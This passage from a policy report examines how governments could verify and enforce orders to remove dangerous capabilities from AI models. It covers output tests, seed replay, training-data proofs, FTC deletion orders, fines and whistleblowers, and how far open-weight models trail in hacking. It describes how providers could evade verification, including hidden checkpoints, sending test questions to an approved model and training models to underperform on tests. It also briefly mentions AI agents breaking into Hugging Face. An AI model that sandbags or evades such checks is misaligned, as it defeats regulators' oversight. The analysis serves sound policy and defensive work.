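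A provider that expects the test can defeat it. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a rounded version of the model and the rest from the real one. A provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the approved model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing it does not certify an honest service.

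Missing safeguards would be even harder to notice. Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so a test using Wikipedia prompts would probably find no difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The agency would have to send requests that should trigger the filters, and a dishonest provider would watch for those. Testing could also violate companies' terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or use broader clauses that might cover it, so a mandate should explicitly permit testing.

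The agency can learn much more if the provider also records the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed a finished conversation to a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and predict what each token should have been. More than 98% of the tokens matched when the provider was honest. Rounding the weights to four bits could be detected within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took thousands. When the provider and the trusted copy used different chips, the smallest changes sometimes could not be distinguished from harmless differences.

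This kind of replay requires no extra computing from the provider, and the agency can choose conversations after they have happened, so the provider cannot prepare for known test questions. But the agency needs access to users' conversations and a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. Karvonen and colleagues tested rounding, wrong settings and software bugs, so their results do not show how quickly replay would expose a model with a restored capability.

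### Proving what a model was trained on

If a government orders a developer to filter its training data, an inspector must confirm that the final weights came from the declared data and that this data contains nothing forbidden. Querying the finished model will not establish either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that statistical tests cannot reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular record, especially if the model is large.

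In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose examining the training process. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order for the data afterwards. It then gives the inspector the data, the training program and a series of checkpoints. The inspector can rerun training between some of the checkpoints and compare the results.

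Choi and colleagues also use a check that takes less computation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, but this advantage fades. If the log shows that the model trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should therefore predict them unusually well. An inspector with a collection of forbidden papers can look for the same effect in each checkpoint, but can't detect training on papers missing from the collection.

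Methods like the one in *Deep Ignorance* depend on keeping certain data out of training, and it is harder to prove that data was left out than that it was used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a permanent record, made during training, that can be used to check whether a given sample was included. With this record and the published weights alone, an inspector can catch a developer that trained on undeclared data. To catch a developer that falsely claims to have left a sample out, the inspector also needs access to the training data. Even then, a paraphrase of a forbidden paper is a different sample, so the inspector would still have to search all the training data by subject.

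A zero-knowledge proof could in principle keep the data secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed data. To check compliance with a filtering order, they could ask how many documents an agreed classifier flags as dangerous, without reading any of them.

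According to the survey, training is substantially harder to prove than answering a question. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but these are sums of timings for separate operations on artificial data, not measurements from proving a complete training run. A training run of 10^26 operations costs an estimated $210 million. If proving it cost 50 times as much, roughly the multiple for proving answers with Sable, the proof would cost about $10 billion. Rerunning a random 1% of the training would cost about $2 million, which a large developer could afford, though the inspector would need access to the data and similar chips.

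Secure hardware is probably the closest to practical use on a large model. Its enclaves could fingerprint each batch of data as it arrives and sign the log. Asad and Grunseid found that secure mode reduced training speed by 10% to 13% on eight chips, using models of about 40 billion parameters. They did not measure how much encrypting the traffic between machines would slow training, and the largest training runs spread the work across thousands of machines.

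## How developers could evade a mandate, and what would detect it

Fingerprints and secure chips can link a public service to a tested model, but only on computers that the inspector knows about. A developer that wanted to keep a forbidden capability could serve the approved model to the public and keep an unrestricted one on computers the inspector doesn't know about.

### Keeping the earlier weights

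After unlearning, an outsider has to work to recover the capability, but the company can load a checkpoint saved before the unlearning. That checkpoint is easy to hide, since a model the size of Inkling fits on a portable drive.

Filtering leaves no such checkpoint from the main training run. But the developer may have trained an unfiltered model for comparison, as Moonshot did, and may still have the documents the filter removed. It can use those documents to fine-tune the released model as any attacker would, but with better engineers and far more computing power. Many of the documents are published papers, so a developer that deleted its copies could collect those again.

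Removing a capability from a released model therefore restricts the public much more than the developer. To restrict the developer too, the government has to order it to delete the earlier weights and anything else that would make the capability easy to rebuild.

### Building the capability into the next model

An order that names one model leaves the next one unregulated. A developer could comply fully and then train a successor on new material about the same subject. It could also save the old model's outputs before deleting the weights, then train the successor on them to preserve the ability through distillation. To prevent this, the order has to cover later models and the outputs of deleted ones, and the regulator has to repeat the recovery test on each successor.

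*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to police an international ban on such research. One is to test models for capability gains that a company's declared work cannot explain. If a model suddenly got better at writing exploits, inspectors would have reason to look more closely at its training data, though the cause might be innocent, since better programming skills also make a model better at hacking. A developer could train a model to do worse on tests, so inspectors should fine-tune it themselves and compare its test scores with its performance in ordinary use.

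### What an order to delete would involve

A thorough deletion order would probably need five steps:

1. The developer lists every copy of the weights that has the capability, including backups, fine-tuned versions and copies at cloud companies or partners. It also lists the documents it filtered out and any outputs it saved for training.
2. Inspectors fingerprint the files, check the list against storage records and training logs, and interview staff.
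3. They compare the old model with the new one.
4. The developer deletes the files while inspectors watch, and instructs its partners to delete theirs.
5. Senior staff swear that no other copies exist.

An auditor has to compare the old checkpoint with the new one before the old one is deleted. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), a paper on auditing unlearning, warns that a model can lose all trace of particular records because the unlearning damaged the whole model. With both checkpoints, the auditor can look for changes that affect only the targeted records. The regulator could keep a sealed copy of the old checkpoint in case of later disputes, but someone might steal it, and the government could restore the capability whenever it chose.

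Inspectors can confirm that a company deleted the files on its list, but they can't prove that the list was complete. If the government later decides that it overestimated the danger, the developer may have to repeat an expensive training run.

### Three orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a critical study, dates the FTC's first use of it to 2019. Three later orders set these terms:

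| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | Evidence of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from closed accounts; facial data taken from users' pictures without express consent; models built on users' biometric data | 30 days for the photos and videos, 90 days for the rest | Sworn statements, then a sworn compliance report after a year |
| WW International (2022) | Children's data collected without direct notice to parents; models built on children's data | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
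| Rite Aid (2024) | Photos and videos from its facial recognition system; data and models derived from them | 45 days, plus 60 days to tell outside recipients to delete theirs | Sworn statement; copies of the instructions and of any replies |

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used customers' pictures to train facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them all until at least October 2019. Yet the settlement relied on the company's own statement, this time under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the photos and the facial recognition models.

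The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* also gave the agency ways to check compliance. For 20 years it could demand more sworn reports and inspect records at ten days' notice, interview anyone at Everalbum who agreed to talk, and have staff pose as customers. The order did not require an outside specialist to search the company's computers for surviving copies. It also let Everalbum keep anything that a court or agency needed as evidence, as long as the company described what it kept and destroyed it afterwards. An AI developer sued over its training data might have to keep old checkpoints for years under a similar exception.

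Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had complied. It addressed the deletion in one sentence of its 2022 compliance report, saying that it had sent the required statements on time. It was still selling facial recognition software that ranked among the best in the world, which it said it had trained on public datasets, purchased images and pictures of consenting employees. According to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*, the company had released a model without Ever users' data in September 2020, before the FTC announced the settlement.

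Everalbum could lawfully train a new face recognition model on different data, because the FTC objected to how the company had obtained its original data, not to face recognition itself. An AI mandate with the same wording would let a developer destroy one model and train an equally capable one on different data.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC announced that they had agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the order's terms on the models. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had identified any such model and that the FTC had not accused the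 companies of training one. In such a case, a sworn statement may confirm only that there was nothing to delete. An order against an AI developer should therefore use fingerprints to identify the files that must be deleted.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned it from doing so for five years and required it to delete the images and anything derived from them. Rite Aid also had to identify every outside business that had received any of this material, tell those businesses to delete it, demand written confirmation and forward any replies to the FTC. The company had been under an earlier FTC order on data security since 2010, which the FTC alleged it had broken. It had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no supporting documents even for some that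 it considered high-risk. Companies may fail to follow government orders for years if nobody asks to see their records.

The FTC has since become less willing to demand deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion, and some Democrats thought it too weak (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). On April 7, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos after holding them for almost twelve years, though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The company says it also deleted the models trained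 on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

An agency can also abandon an order after issuing it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI company, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But withdrawing a deletion order would not bring back a model a company had actually destroyed.

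### Using the model inside the company

A developer may withhold a model from the public and still use it for its own research. Kwon and Casper report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models read private code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which an outside customer could do. A powerful hacking model might therefore have fewer safeguards and more access inside the company than on the market.

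Kwon and Casper examined the main rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require quarterly summaries of internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built solely for scientific research. But developers must give the Commission a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill, would let officials request code, data and weights, but would impose no penalties until a model left the company.

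A mandate could close this gap by requiring developers to register every model above a set level of ability, including those they never plan to release, and to log who uses each one and for what. A complete ban on internal use would be harder to justify, because a developer's safety staff need an unrestricted model to test their safeguards. The regulator could grant them an exemption with a short list of users and an end date.

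### Thresholds, exempt parts and moving abroad

A developer can avoid a rule that applies from 10^26 training operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a lower band, for example from 10^24 to 10^26, in which the regulator would decide case by case whether the rule applies. The regulator would look for warning signs such as a focus on advanced cyber operations. A 2018 US law set a precedent by letting the Federal Reserve choose which banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets face stricter requirements.

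The band would discourage developers from stopping just below the line, but the regulator would have to learn about many more models. At the rental price used earlier, training with 10^24 operations costs about $2.1 million. Many companies that pose no unusual danger can afford that, so officials would need a quick way to clear them.

A developer could also split a system into parts that each fall outside the rule. It might release a model that lacks virology knowledge and separately sell a document library that supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information when it is provided in their context. The remedy is to regulate and test as one system everything that the developer and its affiliates supply for use together. This would still miss combinations of products from unrelated companies. Kwon and Casper add that systems inside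 a company may call on one another and change one another's code, which makes it hard to tell where one system ends and another begins.

Moving abroad helps a developer less if the rule applies wherever its model is offered. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But a company that left could still train and use an unrestricted model privately. Kwon and Casper also note that New York's law has a limited geographic reach. Export controls like those in China's draft catalogue can make it harder to leave with a finished model, but researchers can take their knowledge abroad much more easily, and developers already based abroad don't need to move.

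### Records of computing use

A regulator could require data centres to record which company used which chips, when and for what kind of work. These records would probably expose a developer that secretly trained a leading model from scratch. If the developer had 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about 29 days, which would be hard to explain as routine maintenance.

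Restoring a capability takes far less computing. The rough estimate for DETER is about 7,000 chip-hours, or just over four minutes of the same company's computing. Eight chips with enough memory could do it in about five weeks. Going back to an old checkpoint requires no training.

Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher considers such a cluster effectively undetectable, although researchers usually need much more computing to confirm that an idea works in a large model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), even large training runs are becoming harder to police because better methods get more out of each chip and developers can spread one run over many small sites. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the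 recorded work to check that the records are accurate. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips. This would hinder large training runs while still allowing a model to answer users, but it has many drawbacks.

### Inspectors inside and outside the company

Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI laboratories resembles a practice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, Scher notes, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. This shows that companies can operate with government staff on site. It is weaker evidence that evaluators would catch a hidden model, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, while a reactor stays in one place.

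An evaluator at an AI company could read training plans, attend meetings and ask why a job needed so many chips. No evaluator could read all the code, so Scher suggests having an AI system screen it and report only possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. The evaluator would then have to make sure the company submitted all its code and did not manipulate the AI system.

Surprise inspections could reach sites that a company had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, according to Scher, so there is no record of how well it works. Governments may hesitate to accuse one another so publicly, but a national regulator investigating a company at home would not have that difficulty. However, a company can wipe a drive or carry it out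 before inspectors are let in, whereas chemical plants leave residues. Inspectors would do better to secure storage logs and backups first and look for gaps in them.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees are probably the best source on a hidden checkpoint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists who might know about an undeclared use of a known data centre: the engineers who do the work, the officials who order it, anyone who disguises it, and the staff who run the machines. A secret data centre would involve more people, including builders, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and the finance and legal departments.

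A violation is more likely to be reported if many employees know about it. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 46% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46). If only three know, the chance falls to 9%. Employees are therefore more likely to report a developer for selling an unrestricted model to customers, which takes many people, than for keeping a copy of the weights, which takes one or two.

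Rewards could raise those chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, their information contributed to roughly $7 billion to $20 billion in penalties. This is the strongest evidence for any of these methods, although financial fraud may leave a clearer paper trail than a copied file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that rewards could also tempt employees to invent accusations, so officials would need to check each report before acting on it.

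Informants also need protection from dismissal. California's law protects certain employees who report AI risks, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's. Workers who discover a forbidden checkpoint may have signed a confidentiality agreement, so a mandate should state that such an agreement doesn't prevent them from reporting to the regulator.

Incident reports have a narrower use. The reports that California requires, and that New York will require from January, could alert officials to a theft of weights or to an internal model that did something dangerous. But neither state independently checks what companies submit, and a company hiding a model would have to report itself. California's requirement is less than a year old, so there is little evidence of how well it works. Under it, failing to report an incident is a separate violation, which gives employees something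 specific to report.

### Whether a fine would deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could earn an extra $200 million by secretly selling an unrestricted model to a few customers, and that it faces a 10% chance of detection. The example ignores the company's costs. Existing penalties would then compare as follows:

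| Penalty | Amount | Expected penalty at 10% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Not possible |
| New York, a repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Not possible |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | Above 33% |
| Three months without a model that earns $10 billion a year | $2.5 billion | $250 million | Above 8% |

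The state fines are smaller than the company's $200 million gain, so they would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The European fine is large enough to deter only if the regulator catches at least one offender in three. If the company also had to hand over the gain, a 25% chance of detection would be enough. At a 10% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion, a tenth of the company's annual revenue, to deter on its own.

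Taking a successful product off the market costs the developer far more than any of these fines. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model may therefore deter developers more than its power to fine, even if the withdrawal is brief. Withdrawal also harms customers who did nothing wrong, as the Fable 5 shutdown did. Officials may hesitate to use it for that reason, and developers may count on that hesitation.

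Some kinds of violation are more likely to be detected because more people know about them. If 20 employees know about the secret sales, the 46% chance of detection from the earlier example is high enough for the European fine to deter the developer. If only three people know about a hidden checkpoint, the chance is 9%, which is far too low. A reward at the SEC's rates would offer each of those three between $60 million and $180 million from a $600 million fine, which might make them much more likely to talk.

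All of these figures are illustrative, and the gain is the hardest to estimate. If the faster research from an unrestricted model were worth $2 billion to a developer, the European fine would not deter that developer even if detection were certain. But companies also obey laws to protect their reputations and because their employees do not want to commit crimes. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

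Personal liability could deter employees who would be unaffected by a fine their company could pay out of revenue. Scher suggests requiring sworn statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that the company is doing no forbidden work. An employee who lied under oath could go to prison, so each signatory would have a reason to ask colleagues about old checkpoints before signing, and to refuse if the answers were unconvincing.

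## Copies and rival models beyond a government's reach

Fines and sworn statements bind only people whom a government can punish. They do not restrain someone abroad who has already downloaded a model, or a foreign laboratory about to build one with the same capability.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic was able to cut off Fable 5's users within five hours of Lutnick's letter because they all relied on computers that Anthropic controlled. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an internet connection, and the developer learns nothing about what they do with it.

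OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets more than three million downloads a month, but that count doesn't show how many people have the model. One company's servers may download the same files repeatedly, and anyone with a copy can pass it on without leaving a record. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and what people use them for. A government trying to recall every copy therefore couldn't identify everyone who has one.

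People also alter the copies. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A list of banned fingerprints would have to include every altered version, and anyone could create a new version by changing a single weight.

A model's size is only a partial obstacle to running a copy. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for running it. At $3 per chip-hour, that setup would cost $192 an hour, which a criminal gang could afford but most hobbyists could not. But the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models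 within a year, according to its *Open-weight models*.

### How far open-weight models trail

If a government restricts a hosted model, the model's capabilities stay scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has them too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

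AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It looked for earlier closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to work that requires ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

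In the other tests, the models attacked simulated networks. The main test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the strongest when it came out.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck because it plans poorly, not because it lacks hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns that the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

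Other estimates use different measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, while Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI has published its own comparisons, which the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* summarises. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

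| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for the best model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro against the best closed models | About 8 months |
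| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because the questions end up in training data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the report's figure is close to Epoch's. For hacking, about half a year seems a reasonable estimate.

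### What the Kimi K3 tests found

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and CAISI released a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit when given known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

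The final stage of an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never reached it in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. K3 did better on AISI's 32-step network attack. It got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven.

The agencies called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare capabilities, but the public uses those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so a member of the public might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

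Open-weight models have improved since then. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's source code, which let the model work out what each one repaired, but had not yet sent them to users.

Closed models have advanced further. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI made available to the public in July, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the model an easier start than AISI intended. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, one could match that result by mid-2027.

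### Distillation and theft

A foreign laboratory can shorten the lag by distilling a stronger model, often through accounts that hide its identity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

The dates raise doubts about how much Moonshot could have copied. Fable 5 had been open to the public for a total of less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so any distillation was either quick or relied on access the public did not have. Fable's filters also diverted suspicious hacking requests, so distillation through the public service would have done little to improve K3's ability to write exploits. This fits K3's poor results at the final stage of ExploitBench, though Moonshot may have been behind in that area anyway.

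On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In the same article, an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Stricter checks on customers could lengthen the lag considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese laboratories would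 still catch up somewhat later.

A thief who stole the weights would get the whole model without the developer's filters. Copying a model the size of K3 over a network would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but two weeks at 10 megabits per second. Text answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a developer could probably cap outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights without much inconvenience to customers. The cap would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

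### Where control is still possible

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The most obvious are the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out chips.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which American law can reach. K3's size makes this more plausible, because anyone who can't run it at home has to rent servers. Moonshot has some control over the largest hosts, because K3's licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.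 Sharma also reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

A cloud company would first have to recognise a banned model. Fingerprints miss altered copies, so the company would have to compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy, which means inspecting its customers' private work. Checking customers' identities is easier. In the remote access bill that the House passed in January, cloud services include any that let a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The bill could let the Commerce Department control who rents the chips, even if nobody checks which models those customers run.

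Chip controls work more slowly, and mostly affect models that don't exist yet. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that DeepSeek still released a competitive model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. The controls also have gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and gets around the restrictions by renting others through the cloud. Nobody knows how much the controls add to China's lag, or how much more they would add without those gaps.

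A government can also decide which models its own staff use. Sharma observes that every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models works this way, including an instruction to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. These rules may protect official secrets, but they don't stop attackers from using the models.

### What a ban would require

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government that wanted to try would need at least the following:

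1. **A test before publication.** The administration's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which MacCarthy wants to change. If officials find the danger afterwards, they can only make copies harder to get.
2. **A definition that covers altered copies.** The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company running one on its own servers, a version that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.
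3. **Legal authority.** Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. The January 2025 export rule on weights did not cover open-weight models at all, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.
4. **Help from other governments.** A website or data centre outside the country can go on supplying the model.

MacCarthy answers the complaint that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies by comparing it with bans on guns and on child sexual abuse images. Governments enforce those bans imperfectly, but the bans still make guns and images harder to obtain. The comparison works for casual users, who would have to search the dark web for model files they can now download with a click. It works less well for a state or a well-funded gang, which needs only one copy and a data centre abroad.

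MacCarthy therefore wants an agreement with China, whose developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. China's draft export catalogue suggests that Beijing also wants to keep attack tools from spreading. But the two governments may not want the same thing. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, sees the Trump administration's plans to blacklist Chinese companies mainly as a way to protect investment in American models.

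### The case for open release

Almost everything outsiders know about removing capabilities comes from models whose weights they could modify. Researchers could not have carried out the attacks on *Deep Ignorance*, RMU and published tamper defences through a chat interface. AISI calls the release of highly capable hacking models an irreversible risk, but it also relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

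Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

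Open weights also bring prices down, since any company with servers can sell access to the same model. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote in a July 24 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that openness spreads the gains of AI more widely. These companies have a financial interest in openness because they sell the chips, servers and cloud services used to run open models. Smaller firms agree, however. In a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

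The June shutdown gave foreign buyers another reason to want weights of their own. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm its own AI companies as well as its customers. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it through such a shutdown, because of the same permanence that troubles regulators. Sharma notes, however, that the hospital still depends on the developer for the next version, which a government can block.

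Few people in this argument want to ban open weights altogether. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. The Manhattan Institute proposes shielding American laboratories from antitrust suits when they cooperate against distillation, if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This proposal depends on reliable tests of what someone could do with the weights once they are published.

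### What a delay is worth

An American order against a hosted model has little effect on when a foreign laboratory catches up, unless it also hinders distillation. The order mainly determines who can use the capability until then. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, the order protects hardly anyone but still burdens customers.

A ban on publishing a model's weights delays public access to its capabilities only until another developer publishes a comparable model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of K3, which is better at hacking, on July 27. Blocking GLM-5.2 alone would therefore have delayed access by about six weeks. A rule covering every Chinese developer would have delayed it longer, because the next comparable model would have had to come from another country.

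AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a six-month lead would let people learn of a danger from closed models and use those models to help plan for it. The benefit can be large when defending against hacking. If defenders use a restricted model to find a set of flaws, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fixes every three months, about 40% would still be exposed after four months and about 20% after seven. But the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can also guide attackers, so the software's makers have to deliver updates quickly.

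A short lead is useful only if defenders have the model. The June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese developers by making American models look unreliable. Restricting public access while letting vetted defenders use the model, as the Commerce Department did from June 26, makes much better use of the lead.

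Biological weapons differ from hacking because software updates can't protect people from them. A delay mainly adds months in which few people have the capability, which is valuable if the harm could be catastrophic. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so a government considering a limit aimed at biological weapons would have to measure the lag for biology separately.

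## What regulators must understand, and who can supply it

Measuring how far open-weight models trail in biology would take people who understand both pathogens and language models. Officials need the same mix of skills to assess a developer's claim that it has removed a capability. Developers usually present this claim as a test score, and the tester's choices can greatly change that score.

### Five questions behind one score

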